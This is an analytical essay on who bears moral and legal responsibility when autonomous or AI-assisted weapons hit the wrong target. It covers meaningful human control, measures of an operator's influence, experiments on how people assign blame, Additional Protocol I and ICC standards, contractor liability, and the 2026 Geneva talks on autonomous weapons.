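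Lukas Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that any gap in accountability is "a result of deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not of AI itself. He compares a commander who delegates the execution of an attack to software with a ship's captain who is asleep when a negligent collision occurs. The commander remains responsible for the attack, as the captain does for the ship. Filler warns that leaders may use AI as a "moral car wash", with confidence scores and procedures making an attack feel technically authorised instead of personally chosen.

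Undiscoverable faults are a problem for this view because no institution chose them. Filler could answer that commanders shouldn't use a system whose behaviour they can't reliably foresee, and that many supposedly undiscoverable faults are therefore the result of poor testing. That is often true, but even good testing misses some faults.

Part of the dispute comes from the word "responsible", which can mean having to answer for an attack or deserving blame for it. An army can require a commander always to explain what happened and correct it, but it can't make a rule that the commander always deserves blame. Filler himself writes that leaders are not punished for every failure, but are removed for failing to build organisations that act responsibly without constant supervision. His argument shows that an army can always have someone who must answer for an attack. Sparrow asked whether that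 person could fairly be blamed, and in some cases the answer is still no.

### Control without contact

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control in 2018. *Tracking* requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what it can do and to recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects. An army can check that there is such a person before an attack, as well as trace blame afterwards.

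A drone whose detector has no class for ambulances fails the tracking condition even with a perfect communications link, because it behaves the same whether or not an ambulance is present. It also fails the tracing condition if the operator doesn't understand how the detector works and the detector's engineers don't know how the army uses it.

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, objects to the tracking condition with the example of a thermostat that its owner can set only in the morning. The owner forgets to allow for a visit from a colleague whose medical condition makes cold dangerous, and the thermostat lowers the temperature. The thermostat does not respond to the moral reason for keeping the room warm, but Wood argues that the owner still controls it and has simply failed in a duty.

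The example works because the owner could have known in the morning that the colleague would visit. If the colleague had arrived unannounced at noon, the owner could have done nothing about the temperature, and it would be odd to say the owner controlled what happened to the colleague. Wood is right that a person can control a machine that doesn't recognise moral reasons, but the owner's control covers only what the owner could have taken into account when setting the thermostat.

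The same limit applies to Wood's own proposal. He argues that people can keep meaningful control of a weapon without live contact if they restrict its use and targets beforehand, an idea similar to Devitt's advance control directives. He distinguishes "will-extending" systems, which carry out what their users intend, from "will-offloading" ones. He also says that some definitions of meaningful human control require live oversight and so amount to a disguised ban on fully autonomous weapons.

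Refugees may still enter the area after launch and be killed. Wood can reply that the commander remains responsible for judging the area safe enough for the length of the mission. If that judgement was careless, the commander is to blame for the deaths. If it was careful and the refugees' arrival was unforeseeable, the commander has to answer for the decision but may not deserve blame. Setting limits beforehand therefore makes clear who decided, but doesn't guarantee that someone will be to blame for every wrongful death.

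Wood also assumes that states and companies act in good faith and try to obey the law, which is reasonable when asking whether control is possible at all. But a commander who sets very wide limits to avoid making choices is technically following the same procedure, so an army needs someone to check the limits before launch.

### Operators who take the blame for others

People may also blame an operator for a failure that was largely other people's fault. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position the moral crumple zone, because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technological system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Her examples included the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

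Some operators who attract blame are at fault. The commander of the Iranian launcher, for example, knew he had no approval to fire at the airliner. Elish's idea can still apply to such operators. They may deserve some of the blame but take more than their fair share because others escape it.

Devitt draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who argues that many civilian deaths classed as accidents result from rules, procedures and training, and that commanders could prevent them by changing these. Armed forces often attribute civilian deaths to a few "bad apples". Devitt uses the term "cooked apples" for good soldiers whom the system puts in untenable positions, where others may blame them unfairly or they may suffer from blaming themselves.

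Devitt's main civilian example is an Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. By Devitt's account, the car's software kept reclassifying Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. The test driver was on her phone. Uber had earlier reduced the crew from two people to one and turned down safety settings that caused too many distracting alerts.

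A prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Devitt's statement that a judge found the driver solely liable goes further than this legal outcome. Looking away from the road was a plain case of culpable ignorance, but Uber should also have expected it. Radar operators in the Second World War began to miss signals during long watches, and researchers have known since then that people lose concentration when they monitor something for hours.

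If being in an untenable position excuses soldiers, almost any soldier could claim to be in one, because war almost always involves pressure. Devitt's practical proposals help with this problem by having researchers ask operators about their responsibility for decisions while studying how they work, and by adapting a workplace-safety framework to identify psychological risks from AI. If an army recorded before an attack that operators had too little time to check targets, an operator who later said so would have evidence, and commanders who had ignored the record would have a weaker excuse.

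### Measuring a person's influence

One sign of a moral crumple zone is an operator who is officially in charge but has hardly any influence on what happens. Douer and Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, devised a way to measure that influence over many decisions. They divide the uncertainty left in the outcome once the machine's output is known by the total uncertainty in the outcome:

responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

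Here Z is the outcome (attack or no attack) and Y is the machine's output. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is calculated from the probability p of each possible outcome:

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

Suppose the machine recommends attacking half of the vehicles it detects, and the operator always agrees. An observer who doesn't know the recommendation for a given vehicle has a 50:50 chance of guessing the operator's decision, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the recommendation removes that uncertainty, so the operator scores 0/1 = 0.

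Another operator reverses 10% of both kinds of recommendation at random. The drone still attacks half of the vehicles, so the total uncertainty is still 1 bit. An observer who knows the recommendation can now predict the outcome correctly only 90% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is

−(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.47 bits,

and the operator scores 0.47.

This score measures how much the machine's recommendations influence an operator's decisions, not whether those decisions are right. An operator who reversed a random 10% of each kind of recommendation would score 0.47. If 10% of each kind were wrong, an operator who reversed exactly those would get the same score. An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 1, while one who checked every recommendation and found them all correct would score 0. An operator who always did the opposite of what the machine recommended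 would also score 0, because the machine's output would still predict every decision.

The measure is also unreliable when the link fails, because Douer and Meyer assume that nothing blocks information inside the system. Suppose the operator always agrees with the machine but needs the link to send each order to attack, and 31% of those orders are lost at random. The formula then puts human influence at 0.48, even though the operator has added nothing to the machine's choices and all of the apparent influence comes from lost messages. If an enemy jammed the link, an investigator using the formula could therefore attribute the enemy's influence to the operator.

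Douer and Meyer applied the model to an imaginary autonomous weapon with an operator who makes the best use of the machine's advice. In their main example, the operator's score fell below 20% once the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects. They conclude that policies requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, and that an operator with little influence may face unjustified liability. Their model gives the same score whether operators must approve attacks or can only veto them, because it leaves out time and lost messages, which make the two rules so different over a bad link.

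In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) then tested the model on 60 students acting as factory inspectors. Each student judged whether an item was defective from the length of a rectangle, and a machine gave advice with a red or green signal. The weaker machine was right 69% of the time and the stronger one 87%. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that the students' own ability matched one of these two levels.

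| Student's ability | Machine's ability | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
| Weaker | Stronger | 12% | 46% |
| Stronger | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| Stronger | Stronger | 47% | 60% |

The prediction was badly wrong only for weaker students with the stronger machine. They overestimated their own ability and overruled the machine too often, so they had more influence than they should have had and made worse decisions than if they had simply obeyed it. But the students judged their own influence fairly accurately. On a seven-point scale, the weaker ones rated their contribution at 4.3 with the weaker machine and 2.5 with the stronger one.

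Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two scores for a single event because an average over many decisions can't show whether someone acted well in one of them. The first measures the person's share of the information behind the decision, and the second measures how reasonable the choice was given that information.

Their worked example translates easily into targeting. A machine flags a vehicle as hostile, which by itself would put the probability that it is hostile at 72%. The operator's own observation suggests the vehicle is harmless and by itself would put that probability at 1%. Together, the two put it at 8%. The operator spares the vehicle, which turns out to be hostile. The operator supplied 79% of the information, so the error was largely human in origin, but the choice gets the maximum reasonableness score of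 1.

This is much closer to a judgement of blame, but it has two gaps. What counts as reasonable depends on how heavily someone weights each type of error. In the example, missing a real target counts twice as much as a false alarm, and an army that gave little weight to civilian deaths could make many reckless attacks score as reasonable. The calculation also starts from the information the operator had and doesn't account for why the operator didn't have more. An operator who switched off a warning could score as well as one misled by a fault that nobody could have discovered.

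### How people assign blame

How responsible people feel also depends on how much choice they have. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. They had up to seven seconds to choose an action in each emergency. An AI system left them six, four, two or one of the six listed actions, though they could also reject them all. The researchers rigged the last emergency so that every action led to a crash.

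Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than the others. They also felt that they knew less and had contributed less to the crash, which fits the knowledge and control conditions. They had made the most accurate decisions in the first nine emergencies, because the AI had left them only the correct action. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference to how responsible people felt.

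An army could make operators feel responsible by adding an option without giving them much real control. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices. In their experiment, participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not solve the problem. An operator whose only options are to approve a target or explain a refusal to an impatient commander may be in a similar position.

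Observers' judgements are less consistent. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, reviews earlier experiments with conflicting results. When a human driver and an automated one shared control of a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated driver less. In another set of driving cases, people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. Which driver people blame more seems to depend on whether they are dividing blame between two members of a team or comparing separate accidents.

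The order of events may matter too. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a person and an AI system involved in hacking bank accounts. In some versions, one asked the other to make money, and the other chose to do it by hacking. Participants put more blame on the one that did the hacking, whether human or AI. If people judge military attacks the same way, they may blame the operator who sent the order or the weapon that struck more than whoever set the task.

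A 2019 study by Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz suggests that the chain of command also affects blame. The researchers asked people about a strike on a terrorist compound that might kill a child. The decision fell to a human drone pilot, an AI system or an autonomous drone. Most participants thought that all three should launch the strike, but they blamed humans and machines differently for their choices. The researchers proposed that people see a human pilot as part of a command structure that can justify the pilot's choice, and are less willing to see a machine that way.

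No participant in these experiments had to divide the blame for one failed cancellation among an operator, a commander and an AI system. The experiments also left out the maintenance officer who postponed a repair, so they can't show whether observers would blame that officer without an investigator pointing out the postponement.

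## What the law asks of people who act on unreliable information

An operator can be morally to blame for an attack without having committed a crime, and a State can be liable for a strike even if no court would convict anyone for it. Lawyers therefore ask separately whether an attack broke the law of war, whether someone committed a crime by taking part in it, and who owes compensation. A failed communications link may resolve one of these questions but not the others.

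### Checking the target and calling off the attack

The main duties are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and does not have special protection, as an ambulance does. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They may not attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it later becomes apparent that the target is not lawful or that the harm would be excessive, the attack must be cancelled or suspended.

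The duty to verify a target depends on what is "feasible" in the circumstances. When they joined the Protocol, Britain and several other States declared that "feasible" means what is practically possible at the time, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. An operator with 12 seconds and one camera can do very little, while a planner with two weeks can compare databases, ask for a new satellite picture and find out who last checked an entry. Most of the duty therefore falls on the people who have time, and they can't discharge it by passing the target to an operator who has none.

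The Protocol requires anyone in doubt about whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one, but it sets no percentage of certainty. An operator who knows that most flags are wrong is in doubt about the people in a flagged vehicle.

Article 57 doesn't specify who has to cancel an attack. Britain's declaration limits this duty to people with the "authority and practical possibility" to do so. On that reading, an operator whose cancellation never arrives because of jamming has not broken the rule. The commander who launched the drone with a failing link had an earlier duty to choose suitable weapons and methods, and the later jamming doesn't excuse a bad choice.

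### Launching a weapon that nobody can recall

Whether an army may launch a weapon it can't recall is disputed. Those who think this is lawful can point out that armies have always done it. Nobody can recall an artillery shell or an unguided bomb, and hardly anyone thinks Article 57 bans them. The duty to cancel an attack begins only when a problem becomes apparent, and its wording doesn't require a State to build weapons that can turn away.

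Opponents can reply that a shell lands within a minute or so, while a drone may search for an hour, so civilians have far more time to arrive. The Protocol also requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations. On this view, a State would be evading the treaty if it escaped the duty to cancel an attack simply by building the drone without an antenna.

The second argument supports limits on such weapons more than a complete ban. *Command Responsibility*, a 2021 article by the US Army lawyer Miller, explains that when several weapons would achieve the same lawful advantage, the attacker must use the one with the least risk to civilians. If a recallable drone would do the job equally well, the commander must choose it. Under heavy jamming, the drone may not work as well, and a weapon that nobody can recall may then be lawful, provided the commander has good reason to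 expect the facts to stay the same until impact.

The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 addresses a similar problem by requiring a drifting contact mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it. No treaty sets an equivalent time limit for drones.

### States outside the Protocol

The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Türkiye have not ratified Additional Protocol I, while Russia, China, Britain and Ukraine have. The Protocol doesn't govern the strike on the school at Minab, because neither the attacking State nor Iran is a party.

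Much of this gap is filled by customary law, the rules that bind States because States generally follow them and accept them as law. A 2005 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) concluded that the duties to verify targets and to cancel unlawful attacks are customary. Miller notes that the United States supports many of the Protocol's provisions because they match its longstanding practice or customary law. Since 2023, the Pentagon's law of war manual has also told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

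Agreement on a general duty can hide disagreement about its details. At talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in September 2026, Türkiye said that the word "must" in the draft reflected each State's own existing obligations, according to a United Nations transcript. It added that its acceptance of the wording did not mean the rules were settled customary law. Two allies could therefore share one targeting network while accepting different treaty duties to check what the network shows them.

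### What a reasonable commander would have believed

Courts judge a decision by the information available when someone made it. The best-known example concerns Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark in late 1944 because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him through it. In hindsight there was no military need for this, but in the Hostages case of 1948 a US military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because it judged the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time". The tribunal convicted him of other crimes.

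The international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a more demanding test in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. On excessive civilian harm, the judges asked what a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected.

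The difference matters when a channel fails. A commander who never opens a report about dropouts can truthfully say that the link appeared sound. That might satisfy the Rendulic test, but leaving the report unopened isn't a reasonable use of information. Miller takes the stricter view that commanders must seek out information reasonably available to them. They may not rely on assurances from superiors or subordinates if they should have known that the information was unreliable.

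Relying on information with a known fault is unreasonable only if the fault affects a fact that the attack depends on. A commander who knows that the video is 20 seconds old can still use it to attack a bridge, but not to pick out a moving truck. A crew who know that their IFF misses many friendly replies can't reasonably treat the lack of a reply as proof that a target is hostile.

Reasonableness also depends on what else the person could do in the time available. Failing to use a voice radio that still works is hard to defend, but the crew of a gun battery under missile attack may have no such option. In either case, judges consider what the person knew or could have found out, not what someone else in the army had recorded in another database.

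### Intent, knowledge and honest mistakes

A breach of Article 57 isn't automatically a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or against medical transport that displays the red cross. Unless the Statute provides otherwise, the person must have acted with intent and knowledge. A person knows that a consequence will follow if they are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events", which the court's appeals judges interpreted in 2014 as virtual certainty.

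A mistake of fact is a defence if it removes the required intent or knowledge, and the Statute doesn't require the mistake to be reasonable. An operator who carelessly but honestly mistakes an ambulance for a military truck therefore hasn't committed this crime. A court may doubt that a very careless mistake was honest, but that is a question of evidence. The Statute also has no express rule for operators who switch off a warning to avoid knowing.

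Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough to make an unlawful attack a war crime. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". In Galić, the Yugoslav tribunal held that this includes recklessness but not negligence. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) cites a 2008 ICC decision for the narrower view that crimes of this kind require direct intent. An operator who thinks a marking is probably a red cross and attacks anyway might be guilty under the Yugoslav tribunal's approach but not under the ICC's.

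A court could punish recklessness about whether a target bears the red cross without punishing every commander who expects civilian losses. The law of war lets commanders accept some civilian deaths when they attack a military target, so one argument against a recklessness standard is that criminalizing known risks would make many lawful attacks crimes. But that permission covers harm to people near a lawful target, not indifference to whether the target itself is lawful.

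The ICC's standard of virtual certainty also works oddly when a fault affects many attacks. In the earlier example, 20 of every 1,000 attacks needed cancelling, and 31% of cancellations failed over the unrepaired link. The chance that any one attack would wrongly go ahead was 0.02 × 0.31, or about 0.6%, and nobody could call that virtually certain. The chance that it would happen at least once in 1,000 attacks was

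1 − (1 − 0.0062)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 99.8%.

An officer who postponed the repair could thus be virtually certain that somebody would be wrongly killed, without knowing who or when. A court would be very unlikely to convict on this basis. The officer didn't direct an attack against anyone, and by the same reasoning any general who fights a long war could be virtually certain of some mistaken killings. But the calculation shows why a law about intended attacks does so little to address a fault that many people knew about.

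National law can punish carelessness that international criminal law doesn't cover. American military law, for example, makes negligent dereliction of duty an offence, which could cover a signaller who failed to report a fault. National prosecution is also more likely in practice, because the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Iran don't belong to the ICC. The court can try their soldiers mainly for crimes on the territory of States that have accepted its jurisdiction, such as Ukraine.

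### When a superior "should have known"

Under the Rome Statute, military commanders can be liable for crimes by forces under their effective control, even if they didn't order them. The commander must have known, or "should have known" in the circumstances, that the forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish those crimes. The "should have known" test is close to a negligence standard. The Yugoslav tribunal asked instead whether a superior "had reason to know", which required that information suggesting possible crimes was already available to the superior. A commander who never asked for reports would be less likely to be liable under that test.

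But command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. If a false label leads an operator into an honest mistake, the operator has committed no crime, so the commander isn't liable under this doctrine. A malfunctioning weapon can't count as the subordinate, because only people commit war crimes. The commander can still be guilty of personally directing an unlawful attack, but that also requires intent and knowledge.

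Distance can also limit what a commander can do. In 2018 the ICC's appeals judges, by three votes to two, acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese leader whose troops had committed crimes in the Central African Republic. One reason was that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties he faced as a remote commander. A general whose network is down could make the same argument, though it would be weak if the general had accepted an unreliable network.

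Miller uses command responsibility differently, to define meaningful human control. In his view, a weapon is under such control if its design lets commanders understand its abilities and limits, restrict at least the time and place of its use, and investigate effectively when it does something unexpected. The last condition would rule out a weapon that leaves no usable record. He argues that commanders can be held accountable even after an unforeseeable action, because they have duties to train their forces and to investigate and remedy violations. These duties make a commander answerable for the attack without making them guilty of the deaths.

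### Heller's comparison with human soldiers

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, argued in 2023 that gaps of this kind are not a special objection to autonomous weapons. As Bo reports his view, a soldier who attacks a vehicle because he genuinely but wrongly believes it is an enemy tank is not criminally responsible either. The operator of a normally reliable missile that malfunctions and kills civilians is also not responsible, unless the operator suspected that it might. Heller therefore thinks an accountability gap should worry people only if it is larger than the one that already exists when human soldiers fight. He expects autonomous weapons to misidentify fewer targets than people do, and so to produce fewer such cases.

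Bo replies that the comparison hardly fits how armies use AI, because people and software now make targeting errors together. Programmers choose the classes, other workers label the pictures, and the software then shapes what an officer considers. An officer's error may be what one scholar calls a "forced error", one that earlier features of the system made inevitable. Errors in data, equipment and communication can also add to one another. Bo adds that there are no good statistics on how often people misidentify targets, and that an accuracy rate measured on one set of data may not hold in the next war.

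Invented numbers can illustrate their disagreement. Suppose human soldiers carry out 1,000 attacks and hit the wrong target in 5% of them, and nobody is guilty of a crime in 80% of those errors. That makes 40 wrongful attacks without a guilty person. If autonomous weapons err in only 2% of 1,000 attacks, the number falls to 19 even if nobody is guilty in 95% of the errors, which is Heller's point. But if the weapons also let the army attack 5,000 targets in the same time, the number rises to 95.

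Nobody knows the real values, so Heller's conclusion depends on a forecast about accuracy that he can't yet support. But his method is sound, because a critic who counts the unpunished errors of machines must also count those of people.

Bo also objects that the existing gap isn't inevitable. She thinks armed forces use the word "mistake" to cover failures of the whole system, in which each participant can believe that somebody else was at fault. She expects criminal law to pay more attention to omissions, such as a failure to supervise, and to foreseeable risk instead of direct intent. The evidence for this is thin, since Bo writes that nobody has yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or other AI targeting system. The Rome Statute also requires judges to interpret the definitions of crimes strictly, so a real change would probably need an amendment. Most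 of the States with the most advanced weapons would not have to accept it.

Her warning against convicting the nearest person is more convincing. A broader criminal standard could make such convictions more likely, because logs tend to record operators' actions better than their superiors' decisions.

### What States owe, and why developers rarely pay

A State is responsible for what its armed forces do. Under Additional Protocol I, and under a Hague Convention of 1907 that also binds the United States, a State that breaks these rules may have to pay compensation. Nobody has to prove that a particular officer acted with intent. An investigator can also combine what different parts of the State knew. If one office recorded that a building was a school and another put it on a target list, each official may have an excuse, but the State had the information and failed to use it.

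However, a State isn't liable for every wrong target. Article 57 requires only what is feasible, so there may be no breach if the link fault was undiscoverable, but that reasoning doesn't cover a fault that engineers had reported for months. The Protocol also requires its parties to review whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, and a serious review would test what the weapon does without a link.

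Victims have trouble enforcing these duties. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the States involved have accepted its jurisdiction. The countries that sued Iran there over Flight PS752 relied on a civil aviation treaty for jurisdiction. The Court also held in 2012 that States are immune from lawsuits in foreign courts over the acts of their armed forces in war.

Claims against developers are weaker still, at least in the United States. The Supreme Court held in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) that a military contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that only the contractor knew about. A company that hid a known fault in its software would lose this defence.

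Lawsuits over deaths in combat face a further obstacle. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing 290 people. Families sued the United States and companies that had helped to build the ship's air-defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, holding that the law imposed no duty of care towards people the military directs force against in combat, even by mistake. Under that reasoning, the companies would probably not be liable even if the ship's display was badly designed.

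Criminal charges against developers face other problems. Bo notes that it is unclear when a programmer has carried out or caused an unlawful attack. Under the Rome Statute, a person who helps with someone else's crime is generally liable only if they did so for the purpose of facilitating it, and an engineer who trained a detector on too few examples of ambulances had no such purpose.

| Role | Main duty | Mental state required | Effect of a communication failure |
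|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Check the target as far as feasible; cancel if possible | Intent and knowledge at the ICC; recklessness may be enough under the Galić judgment | An honest mistake usually excuses; a known fault may show recklessness |
| Commander | Choose the weapon and its limits; prevent and punish crimes | As for the operator in the commander's own attacks; "should have known" for crimes by subordinates | If it excuses the operator, there is no crime for the commander to answer for; known dropouts count against the decision to launch |
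| Network or maintenance officer | Keep the link working and report faults, mainly under national military law | Negligence can be enough for neglect of duty, but not for a war crime | Evidence of neglect if the officer could have prevented it |
| Developer | Meet the contract; warn of known dangers | Generally the purpose of helping with a crime | Civil claims mostly fail; hiding a fault can defeat the contractor's defence |
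| State | Obey the law of war, review weapons, investigate, compensate | No general requirement | No breach if nobody could have avoided it; probably a breach if the State neglected it |

### The Geneva drafts

Article 57 doesn't mention data links or screens. States have spent more than a decade in Geneva discussing rules specifically for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The law of war already covers these weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, but States have not agreed on a dedicated protocol with specific bans and restrictions.

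The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by a group of government experts, would prohibit using an autonomous weapon whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. Under the draft, States should operate autonomous weapons within a responsible chain of command, restrict their targets, area, duration and number of attacks, and prevent them from significantly changing their own mission settings. To support accountability, States should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces" and train people in what the weapons can and can't do. They must also have effective procedures for investigating incidents.

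Under the clause on stopping a weapon, States are to ensure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "and/or" means that a drone nobody can reach would comply if it shut itself down. This is a sensible way to deal with jamming, but a drone with a self-destruct timer could still hit an ambulance before the time runs out.

The draft has no provision on link quality, data age or log-keeping, and an interface that clearly displays a false label can still comply with it. It covers only weapons that identify, select and engage targets themselves, which excludes decision-support software such as Maven.

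An earlier version had asked States to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for its use. Human Rights Watch objected to deleting this phrase and called these qualities essential to meaningful human control. Losing "predictable" matters least, because the draft still required users to anticipate a weapon's effects. Nothing replaced "traceable", which could have supported a duty to keep the records that investigators need.

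Some of this language evidently returned during 2026 and then disappeared again. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text the experts adopted in September removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as well as to design and development and to ethical considerations. The organisation blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States", for weakening provisions that had wide support.

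The final text was still the group's first agreed set of elements for an instrument. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, summarised it a week later at a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, and it covers responsibility and measures to reduce risk. Those measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

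Before the adoption, the chair also recorded how the group understood its definition of an autonomous weapon. Under that understanding, a system is classified by what it can do, not what it was designed to do. The group also distinguished a particular formation that the attackers have picked out from a class of targets within which the weapon itself selects. A drone that normally flies to an approved vehicle but can hunt for any military truck after losing its link would therefore appear to fall within the definition.

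### Two more years of talks

The treaty's Review Conference met in November 2026 and gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The conference settled on "develop" because some delegations had rejected "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relayed a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that the way to a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reported.

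Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions or bans on autonomous weapons. Its delegate said at the preparatory meeting that existing law applies fully, that these weapons can reduce harm, and that each State should decide how humans control them. If each State decides this for itself, nobody outside that State could object to a rule that relies on a human veto sent over a link that often fails.

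The American position is less clear. On 3 September the US delegate said the latest draft was a good enough basis for further work but still had to separate existing legal duties from other commitments, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). This is a fair concern for a country that has not ratified Additional Protocol I. In November, however, the United States joined Russia in opposing a binding agreement, RTS reported. Miller records an older American objection that "meaningful human control" is too ambiguous and that a machine should carry out the intentions of its commanders and operators.

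The ICRC said that the conference had missed an opportunity. It wants a binding treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. In August, ICRC (2026) also proposed limiting other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Software is more likely to recognise a tank without help than a civilian truck carrying shells, which becomes a target only through its use. Judging that use depends on context that a person would have to supply over the link. This limit would therefore do more than any other proposal in Geneva to reduce the harm from a lost connection, but it would also bar many attacks that are lawful today.

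Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a treaty, told the experts in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, argued that further talks without a mandate to negotiate would stall while armies deployed the weapons. Austria likewise told the preparatory meeting that another round of deliberation would not resolve the remaining disputes.

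By September, 76 States supported negotiations on a binding treaty. Of these, 70 were parties to the Convention, a majority of its members. But under the consensus rule, a single State can block a binding protocol in 2028. Supporters could turn to the UN General Assembly, where 163 States backed a committee resolution in October calling for the negotiation of an instrument. A treaty made there could be stricter, but it would not bind States that refused to join.
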